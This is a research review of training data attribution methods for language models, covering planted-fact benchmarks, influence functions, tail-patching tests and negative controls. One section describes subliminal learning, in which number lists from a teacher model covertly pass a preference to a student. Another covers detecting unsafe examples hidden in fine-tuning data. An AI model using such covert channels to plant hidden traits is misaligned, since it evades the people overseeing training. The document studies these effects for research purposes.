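In the routing task, a depot sends each item to the Cedar queue or the Birch queue, depending on one of its four properties. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Every document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The questions are about other items, such as a valise or a holdall, with new combinations of properties.

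The main experiments use 50 facts and between 1 and 50 documents per fact. Yu and colleagues trained three models on each version of the data, changing only the order of the documents. They left out routing models trained on a single document per rule, because these were right only 55% of the time and had hardly learned anything to trace. One version of the function task pairs each fact document with a distractor, a single line about a different function that gives the same answer, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7".

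If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that the search places among its top N results. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, the influence-function method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was practically zero for any number of documents. The table below gives recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact. Where a cell has two figures, the second is recall after a repair proposed by Yu and colleagues.

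| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

The version of TrackStar in this table omits two of the method's usual corrections, one based on optimiser state and one that reduces the influence of the queries' template, so its scores are not those of the full method.

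Redundancy may not be the only reason for the decline as documents are added. TRAK compresses each gradient, here to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept about 127,000 instead, its recall with 50 documents per fact rose from 0.07 to 0.51. Repetition also changed, because every model in the basic function task trained for about 1,000 steps. A model with one document per fact trained on each document 200 times, while a model with 50 trained on each four times. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of adding documents from the effect of repeating each one less often.

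### Why the evidence disappears

A gradient method scores a document by averaging the scores of its tokens. Yu and colleagues found from these token scores that the evidence for a fact was concentrated in a few tokens, such as the value that a function returns. The fact documents in the function task average about 240 tokens or more, and most of those tokens have little to do with the answer. Averaging over all of them hides the useful signal, an effect that Yu and colleagues call dilution.

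The usual loss, cross-entropy or −log p, makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], which compares p with the probability left over for all other tokens. Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through p, so the chain rule gives both gradients as a multiple of the gradient of p:

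∇L(cross-entropy) = −(1/p) ∇p

∇L(log-odds) = −(1/[p(1 − p)]) ∇p

Dividing one by the other gives

∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) ∇L(log-odds)

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients have the same direction but different lengths. At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is about −1.01∇p and the log-odds gradient is about −101∇p, so the cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth as long. At p = 0.2, it is 80% as long.

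Suppose a document mentions the right answer five times, each with p = 0.99 and a log-odds score of 1, and also contains an unrelated name with p = 0.2 and a log-odds score of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the five mentions contribute 0.05 and the name contributes 0.08, so the irrelevant name outweighs all five mentions of the answer. Under log-odds, the mentions contribute 5 and the name 0.1. The probability of 0.99 is realistic, since the models trained with distractors gave the tokens of fact documents an average probability slightly above 0.99.

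Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the cross-entropy gradient of each training document with the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest token scores. For example, in the version of the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 with the usual score, 0.30 with the ten highest tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six gradient methods, making both changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one example from the routing task, the names of items scored highest with cross-entropy, and a correct document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. But even with both changes, the best gradient method found only about half of the sources in the routing task.

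Part of the damage from distractors comes from their length rather than their wording. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document has 240, so averaging over tokens divides the distractor's score by a much smaller number. Summing the token scores removes this advantage. With log-odds, EK-FAC's recall on the version with distractors was 0.18 using the average and 0.99 using the sum. TRAK also multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The distractors contain random numbers, which presumably makes them harder to predict, and this factor gave them 20 to 30 times as much weight as the fact documents. Distractors as long as the fact documents would have been a fairer test of whether gradient methods confuse similar wording with support.

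Yu and colleagues also tested the repair on FTRACE-TREX, Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5-small, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. They used each method to select 11,522 examples, then retrained the model without those examples, using eight random seeds. A larger drop in accuracy on the 50 facts means the removed examples were more influential. Changing to log-odds increased the drop from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for the dot product. Choosing only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

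This is better evidence of influence than recall is, because it measures what happens to the model. It also shows that influence and recall can differ. Removing every example that annotators had marked as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples that log-odds scores selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 8 to 15 points. Some of these examples evidently taught the model how to answer a type of question, not just one answer.

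### When shared words are informative

BM25 found nearly every source in CATT's function task, even with distractors, because the functions' names are rare. With 50 facts, 50 documents for each and 2,500 distractors, there are 5,000 documents. A function's name occurs in 50 of them, so BM25 gives it a weight of about 4.6. The word "output" occurs in all 2,500 distractors, so its weight is at most 0.7. BM25 still lost a little accuracy in this setting, where its recall was 0.89.

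An overlap can also count against a document. The phrase "the output of" appears in every distractor but in none of the fact documents, so a document that matches on it is not a true source. Shared words also helped in the routing task, where each rule has its own set of property words. On the web, by contrast, many pages may mention a person without giving their birthplace, so a shared name would narrow the search but not identify the source.

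Representation similarity failed for the opposite reason. It ranked every fact's distractors above the documents that taught the fact. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation. They gave models groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shared most of the original's words but had a different meaning. At every depth in the models, the vectors for the original were sometimes closer to those for the sentence with the shared words than to those for the paraphrase. Vectors taken from the last token, which Yu and colleagues used, did worse on one of the two datasets than vectors averaged over all tokens. Models trained to compare meanings made fewer mistakes, but still had difficulty when only a colour, a size or a relation between objects had changed.

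### Look-alikes about the same subject

A harder test would include look-alikes that mention the right name. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created such a test, FakeWiki, in *DataDignity*. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. For each article, they produced paraphrases and new texts that put the same facts in a different context. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep the subject, name, style and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer questions about the article. They then continued pretraining nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the FakeWiki texts and asked them short questions about each article.

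For each model and type of question, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier took the best of eleven standard text searches as their baseline. They counted a search as successful if its top ten results included any valid version of the article. The baseline succeeded 55.7% of the time on plain questions, 36.7% on the same questions hidden in unrelated text, and 12.0% on the same questions asked indirectly. Its average over all five types of question was 37.3%.

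The paper also proposes two new methods. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal response to each document, and averaged 42.3%. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. It averaged 52.2% on articles it had not trained on, and 77.2% on plain questions, but only 17.7% on indirect ones.

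The best way to search also depended on the type of question, because including the question in the search helps only if its words are relevant. For plain questions answered by Qwen3-8B, a widely used embedding model, BGE, succeeded 43.1% of the time when it searched with both the question and the answer, and 30.8% with the answer alone. When the experimenters replaced many of the question's words with unrelated ones, BGE succeeded 16.6% of the time with both and 43.0% with the answer alone.

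FakeWiki doesn't show whether word matching can find true sources, because its baselines don't include BM25. The only purely word-based baseline is MinHash, which almost never succeeded with the two largest models. MinHash estimates what share of all the word sequences in two texts appear in both, so a short answer and a long article score close to zero even if the article contains the answer. The comparison also leaves out gradient methods. Because any correct text in the top ten counts as a success, a search can succeed even if it ranks an anti-document first.

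ScoringModel's results are mainly evidence about entailment. It learned from examples to identify documents that support an answer, and a method could do that without measuring whether training on a document changed the model. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier caution that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, reduced the overlap by changing the facts. In the passages that supported a fact, they replaced a name with a related but incorrect one, such as Google instead of Microsoft, so the passages were coherent but false. They call this paraphrasing in their introduction, although it changes what the passages claim. A false fact serves much the same purpose as an invented one, since the model is unlikely to have learned it elsewhere.

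They measured the share of supporting passages among the top 50 results for three models:

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS (gradients adjusted for the optimiser) | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
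| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the simpler searches, but their figures only partly support this. On the largest model, the gradient cosine did about as well as representation similarity, LESS was well behind it, and the dot product did worse than BM25. BM25 also usually ranked a correct passage at or near the top (its mean reciprocal rank was between 0.68 and 0.83), though it missed most of the others. Retraining gave the gradient methods some further support, as removing the passages they found reportedly changed the model's answers the most.

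Another of their experiments tested look-alikes in style. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and used each method to find them. In a second version, the harmless data included polite refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples except that the reply is safe. They scored each method's ranking of the examples by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example comes first. For Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585 when they added the refusals, and LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. Llama Guard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content, hardly changed, going from 0.782 to 0.766. In the earlier result from Li, Zhao and colleagues, representation similarity picked out a harmful example in at least 96% of cases, but a method can do that by recognising harmful requests, without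 distinguishing a harmful reply from a refusal.

The same method can therefore do very well on one benchmark and poorly on another. BM25's recall was close to 1 in CATT and about 0.3 in *DATE-LM*, while representation similarity scored 0.10 on CATT's function task and up to 0.625 in *DATE-LM*. The tasks and list lengths differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the ranking of the two methods is reversed. This fits the difference in design, since CATT has a unique name for each function and *DATE-LM* deliberately changes names.

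### Is agreement between methods evidence?

When the right answer is unknown, a researcher might run several methods and trust the documents on which they agree. This agreement is stronger evidence if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose a method places an influential document in its top ten with probability 0.8, and a look-alike with probability 0.4. Finding a document in the top ten has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a second method is equally accurate but makes its errors independently, the ratio when both methods place a document in their top tens is 0.64/0.16, or 4. If the second method always repeats the first one's choice, the ratio stays at 2, so the agreement adds no evidence.

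Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how far 12 methods agree. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. Agreement was generally much higher within families than between them, and this pattern was similar across models and datasets.

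One of their measures uses the difference between one method's scores for two documents on a given test item to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between methods based on shared words and those based on embeddings, which suggests that the embeddings still reflect wording to some extent.

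This measure would count a method as a perfect predictor even if it ranked all documents in exactly the reverse order. The prediction comes from a logistic regression with a single weight, which is fitted separately for each test item and can be negative. Schoenegger and Roth found that influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other well, although their rankings hardly correlated on average. They take this to mean that the two methods retain the same information about which document in a pair matters more. It could also mean that the methods agree on some test items and give reversed rankings on others, which would be little help to someone choosing a candidate set.

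Agreement between methods in the same family is weak confirmation because they share their input. Two gradient methods will both miss a document if the model already predicts its important tokens with confidence. Agreement between families should count for more, but CATT suggests it can also mislead. Yu and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a true source above a distractor written for the same fact. Before the repair, the gradient methods did so at most half the time, and representation similarity never did. BM25 did so 99% of the time, so a majority vote could have rejected its correct ranking.

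Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong either. Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods with one another, not with the effects of retraining, so their results are no evidence that any family of methods is more accurate. Most of 1,000 random documents probably have almost no influence on a given answer, so two good methods could order them quite differently. Schoenegger and Roth also examined 60 comparisons by hand and found that BM25 often matched documents because they used the same prompt template. A shared template is a better reason to doubt a result than low agreement, because it could have produced the match without any influence.

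### From planted facts to pretraining

Planted facts can prove that a search has failed, but success on them is weaker evidence that the search would work on a real pretraining corpus. The largest collection in CATT's main experiments has 5,000 documents, while Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages. The models are trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, and the training affects them strongly. With 10 documents per fact, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after the function task and to 19.7% after the version with distractors. A document that appears once among trillions of training tokens may affect a model much less.

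The repair also depends on knowing how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger on the routing task than on the function task, and Yu and colleagues could tell only because they knew the correct documents. They also point out that every answer in CATT is a single token and that each model learns only one task. Longer answers may draw on different documents for different parts.

Many behaviours that models learn in pretraining have no single known source like a planted document. A model's preference for "themselves" over "herself" after a plural subject, for example, may come from many thousands of ordinary sentences, each with a small effect. Researchers looking for the sources of such a preference have no list of correct documents to check their results against, so they have to test how the documents they find affect the model.

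## Do texts that state an answer cause the model to give it?

For a factual question, a researcher can check whether a text states the answer and, separately, whether training on it makes the answer more probable. Chang and colleagues did both for several thousand facts and found that the texts that most often stated the fact were not the ones that most raised the answer's probability.

### One more training step

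Their 8-billion-parameter model went through the 365 million passages of C4 twice during pretraining. They tested it on 5,415 facts from T-REx, a dataset that pairs facts with the Wikipedia sentences expressing them. The sample balances rare and common facts. The two names in a fact occur together in ten or fewer C4 passages for some facts, and in more than 100,000 for others.

Since pretraining the model again without a passage was far too expensive, Chang and colleagues used an extra-training test, which they call tail-patching. They start from the finished model, keep its original training settings, take a single training step on a single retrieved text d, and record the change in the probability of the right answer:

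tail-patch score = p(answer, after one step on d) − p(answer, before)

If the prompt is "Disneyland is named after:" and the probability of "Walt Disney" rises from 0.30 to 0.32, the score is 2 percentage points. They average the scores over the top ten texts for each fact, and then over all the facts. They ran the test on passages from C4 and on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. For each fact, T-REx marks an average of 2.5 of the Wikipedia sentences as stating it. Gecko, in the table below, is an embedding search.

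| Texts chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points | 0.592 | 0.41 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 points | 0.620 | 0.31 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points | 0.365 | 0.90 points |
| T-REx's own marking | – | – | – | 0.52 points |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that entail the fact, but on C4 a training step on one of TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's. On Wikipedia, TrackStar's texts had more effect than even the sentences labelled in T-REx as stating the fact. The gap is slightly wider if only the first text for each fact is counted (1.90 points against 0.89), and it remained when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts.

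The test favours TrackStar because TrackStar chooses texts by their gradients in the finished model, and a tail-patch step moves the finished model along the same kind of gradient. BM25 doesn't use the model at all. But this advantage doesn't guarantee success, since the plain dot product uses the same gradients and its top texts had almost no effect.

The Wikipedia comparison also concerns what a sentence would teach the finished model rather than what the model learned from it during training, since the model was trained on C4 and may never have been trained on those sentences. It still shows that a clear statement of a fact is not always the most effective text for making the model produce that fact.

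### What the influential texts contained

Most of TrackStar's top texts from C4 were visibly connected to the fact. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten texts entailed the fact, and another 40% or so contained at least part of one of the names. Across all the facts, 62% of the texts contained at least part of the answer. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

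Chang and colleagues suggest several ways in which a text could support an answer without stating it. It could strengthen the model's prior, which is its tendency to give an answer before the details of the question have any effect. A model trained on many texts in which "English" follows words about language may give that answer to any question about a language. A text could also show the same relation between other names. For example, the top text for the Disneyland prompt was about Gerlaw City, which is named after a settler called Robert Gerlaw.

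Other texts matched only part of a name. For the answer that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the top text recorded the birth in 1849 of Lars Johan Larsson, who married Sofia Johansdotter. A few texts supported the answer indirectly. The model said that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, and the top text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a reader would probably infer the language. Some texts were noise, such as the podcast announcement for the question about Cadillac.

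It is often hard to tell a useful cue from noise by reading the text. For the answer that Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris, the top text was about a different man, Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec. The model might have learned from this text to associate a French first name with France, or the shared name might only have made the two gradients similar. The tail-patch averages don't help distinguish these possibilities because they combine all types of text.

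Chang and colleagues also traced the wrong answers that the model gave to 1,592 of the questions. Only 7.1% of the top texts entailed the wrong answer. Many of those answers were not really wrong. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where T-REx has "comedian", and he is both. A much larger share of the texts matched only part of a name, which fits the idea that the model guesses when it hasn't learned the answer. But the web contains few texts that entail a false answer, so the low figure is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

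### Does the model rely on cues, or does the test come too late?

These results may mean that the model depends on names, common answers and similar sentences, and that statements of a fact matter less than a reader would expect. Alternatively, the statements may have mattered a great deal when the model was first trained on them, but their effect no longer shows in a step taken after training ends. Saturation would cause this, because a statement's gradient is weaker once the model predicts it confidently.

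If the test comes too late for facts the model has learned, statements should do better on facts it hasn't learned. Chang and colleagues give the Wikipedia results separately for facts the model got right and wrong, in both cases measuring the rise in the correct answer:

| Texts chosen by | Facts the model got right | Facts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx's own marking | 0.32 points | 1.10 points |
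| BM25 | 0.30 points | 0.66 points |
| TrackStar | 0.69 points | 1.42 points |

TrackStar's texts had 2.2 times the effect of the true statements for facts the model already gave correctly, but only 1.3 times for facts it got wrong. A good part of TrackStar's lead seems to come from testing the model on facts it has already learned. That can't explain the remaining lead on facts the model hadn't learned well enough to answer, so cues probably account for some of it. However, TrackStar's texts also include some statements of the fact, and it may be picking the more effective ones.

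The retraining experiment by Yu and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that cues matter, because removing examples chosen by gradients did far more damage than removing every marked statement of the facts. But the model was small and learned the facts in fine-tuning, where each example has more influence than a passage does in C4.

### Questions whose answers are hard to find in the data

The texts that influence a model's answer to an arithmetic question need not contain that answer. A model that has learned to subtract and multiply can work out (7 − 4) × 7 without having read that sum. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with mathematical reasoning questions. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data.

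Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step sums, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. They then used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million documents of 512 tokens, drawn evenly from across pretraining, by their influence on each complete response, including the working. A worked solution is longer than a factual answer and has a larger total loss, so they divided each influence score by the loss on the whole response.

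A larger model, Command R+, searched the top 500 documents for each question, and the researchers checked its findings by hand. For reasoning questions, they also accepted answers whose steps were spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

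An answer's absence from the top 500 documents is informative only if the answer was in the training data, so Ruis and colleagues searched part of the remaining documents. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found answers to individual steps there, and for one they found the full answer. The model seems to have relied very little on these answers, although they were in the data. For the slopes and the equations, they found answers to only three steps, so the absence of slope and equation answers from the top 500 is much weaker evidence about how the model works.

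The influential documents often contained the method instead. With the smaller model, the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions included one that calculates a slope in code or mathematics. With the larger model, this was true for all 20. One such document was a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and divides the difference in y by the difference in x. A reader couldn't answer a particular question from such a document alone, but could by applying its formula to the numbers in the question. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge.

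They also tested statistically whether the model uses the same procedure for every slope question. If it does, the documents that help with one should help with the others. For each pair of questions, they correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. With the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions.

Slope questions also look alike, so Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that keep the wording but remove the need to calculate. One gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for it, again with the instruction to think step by step. Its correlation with the real slope questions averaged only 0.05. A control for the factual questions describes a fictional "Goat Nebula" and then asks for its name, so the model can copy the answer from the question.

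The controls supported the conclusion better for some tasks than for others. In the larger model, the highest correlation between a slope question and any other type of question was 0.30, and 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions exceeded it. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed by the same standard. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations for linear equations come mainly from superficial similarities rather than shared procedure.

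Format probably also contributes to the slope results. One pair of solutions with identical steps and layout had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair reached the same answer by the same steps, but one solution had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Even two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, reached 0.63, apparently because both have short answers in quotation marks. The controls match the real questions in wording, but the responses to them contain no worked calculation, so they rule out question wording as the cause more convincingly than they rule out solution layout.

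It is also risky to conclude from a sample that no document contains the answer. The 5 million documents hold about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, and the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant and it would be odd for a model to need rare texts to multiply small numbers. Their argument is reasonable for the arithmetic task, but less so for the other two.

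They tested removal only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which require adding or subtracting, and then repeated this without the 2,000 most influential questions. Accuracy was 0.38 without those questions, 0.43 without 2,000 chosen by TracIn, and 0.57 without 2,000 chosen at random. The influence scores therefore identified examples that mattered for accuracy. But no one in this study pretrained a model without the documents on slopes, so the role of those documents in the models' arithmetic is only estimated.

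### Influence without visible overlap

A document about slopes at least shares its subject with the question, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training examples can also change a behaviour they have no visible connection to. They called this subliminal learning. Their experiments, and the later ones described here, use fine-tuning or similar further training on a model's output, not pretraining on ordinary text.

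Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue a list of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it for its favourite animal. In one of their experiments, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, and 50.4% afterwards.

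Because training on any list of numbers might have shifted the answers, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The two sets of numbers have the same format and neither mentions an animal, but only the numbers from the teacher with the preference make the student favour that teacher's animal. This is good evidence that those numbers influenced the student's answers, yet a search for shared words or topics would give no grounds for choosing them over the control numbers.

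Cloud and colleagues also varied the student and, according to Tang and colleagues, found no transfer between models that had started from different random parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Varying the student keeps the text the same and changes only the model trained on it. If the numbers carried a message that any model could decode, a different model might have learned from them too.

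A simplified calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start from parameters θ₀, and let the preference move the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the rates at which the outputs change with each parameter. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters move by

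δ ≈ ηJᵀJΔ

and the dot product of this movement with the teacher's is

Δ·δ ≈ η|JΔ|²

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is. The input doesn't have to concern animals. If the student starts elsewhere, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument assumes small changes and access to the teacher's full outputs. It doesn't guarantee that the student will adopt the particular preference.

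Later experiments weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with small Pythia models and counted how many students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the models differed in both initial parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually much weaker, and in Pythia the strongest cases often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

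Researchers disagree about how the numbers carry the preference. Nief and colleagues report one proposal, that the model's output layer ties certain number tokens to certain animals, so making "087" more probable also makes "owl" more probable. Another is that the effect depends on the few positions where the teacher's preference changes its choice of number, because hiding those positions from the student removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a third, in which the instruction given to the teacher acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector.

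Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a vector in the student only when they had created the teacher's preference by adding one. When they had instead given the teacher an instruction, the student acquired the preference without the vector. They suspect that accidental connections in the parameters carry the preference, because adding random noise to the shared parameters made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that preferences spread to related ones, which is evidence against a purely accidental connection. Numbers from a teacher that favours emerald can raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of their comparisons, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured.

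Other results depend on the model and the training method. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, which removes any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, but Tang and colleagues found it with full training too. In the wolf experiment, the figure also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training.

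These experiments show that a set of examples can influence a model's behaviour without visibly overlapping with it. They don't establish how often ordinary documents have such hidden effects, because the student trains on thousands of examples that all come from one teacher with one preference, and a pretraining corpus is far more mixed.

### Does the gap narrow in larger models?

Chang and colleagues also ran TrackStar on models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. The mean reciprocal rank of texts that entail the fact rose with model size and over the course of pretraining. They infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. The larger models also answer more questions correctly (32.4% for the largest on the full set of facts, against 16.3% for the smallest), but this alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because in the largest model TrackStar was slightly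 better at finding entailing texts for facts the model got wrong than for those it got right.

The two measures had not converged at 8 billion parameters, where true statements still had less effect than TrackStar's picks. The evidence for the trend is also limited to three models, trained on one corpus and tested on simple facts.

Ruis and colleagues found answers less often among the top documents for their larger model, but they also asked that model more obscure factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, so the difference may not be due to size. They put 36 other questions to both models, which allows a better comparison. The average correlation between the two models' influence scores on these questions was only 0.02. Even when both models gave exactly the same answer to a question about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this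 to mean that the larger model draws on different documents, as Grosse and colleagues had suggested when they found that influence becomes more abstract with size. A larger model may depend more on texts that state the answer for facts, and more on texts that share only a method or a theme for reasoning and open-ended replies.

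## Which comparisons separate support from coincidence?

When a model answers more questions correctly after extra training on a candidate set of texts, the gain could come from the texts' content, their vocabulary or length, the extra training itself, or luck. To choose between these explanations, the researcher needs comparison sets, such as texts that share the candidates' vocabulary but not their content. Tests that remove the candidates from the training data also need comparison sets, since a model may get worse simply because it had less text to learn from.

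### Negative controls

Epidemiologists have a similar problem, because they often can't assign people to treatments at random. Suppose older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. A researcher can repeat the analysis with an outcome the vaccine can't affect, such as broken bones. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, better health probably explains at least part of the difference in deaths.

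Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, popularised the name for this kind of check. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without the key ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that a negative control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is paired with, and must be open to the same biases as the variable it replaces. In the vaccine example, the vaccine must not affect broken bones, but general health must affect both broken bones and deaths. Political scientists and economists use a closely related check called the placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) describes as looking for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

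An epidemiologist can replace either the exposure or the outcome, and a researcher studying training data can do the same. To replace the exposure, the researcher trains the model on other texts and measures the same behaviour. To replace the outcome, the researcher trains it on the candidate set and measures a different behaviour.

Making sure that the control shares the right biases is harder. If the candidates are long technical articles and the controls are short web pages, the controls give the model less text, so researchers can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the amount of text. Bots and colleagues note that no one can fully verify this condition and that few researchers argue that it holds. In a review of 184 papers they cite, only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias they were addressing.

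A control that shows no effect can also mislead. The study may be too small to detect an effect, or two biases may cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, add that a biased result for the control doesn't necessarily mean the main result is biased. To detect biases that hide real effects, Bots and colleagues suggest using a positive control, a case where the researcher knows an effect exists. With a language model, a researcher could plant an invented fact in the training data and check that the extra-training or removal test detects its influence.

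### What each comparison excludes

The table lists the main comparisons for an extra-training test. The last column gives the expected result if the model learns from the candidates' content.

| Comparison | Rival explanation | Expected result if the content matters |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts, equal in number | Any extra training helps | Smaller gain than with the candidates |
| Random texts matched on length and word frequency | The candidates contain more text, or rarer words | Smaller gain |
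| Texts matched on key words or BM25 score | The vocabulary produces the gain | Smaller gain |
| Paraphrases with the same content in other words | The gain depends on the exact wording | Similar gain |
| Distractors with the same words but without the content | The words are enough by themselves | Little or no gain |
| An unrelated behaviour | The model has improved in general | Little or no change |
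| Held-out queries | The candidates only fit the queries used to choose them | Similar gain |
| Other random seeds | One run was lucky | Similar gain each time |

Further training can raise or lower a model's accuracy whatever the texts contain, so a fair test of chosen texts compares them with random ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) looked for pretraining texts that help a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. They trained OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 chosen texts and compared the result with training on equally many random texts. If they had compared the new model only with the original, they could not have separated the effect of the chosen texts from the effect of 125 more training steps on any texts.

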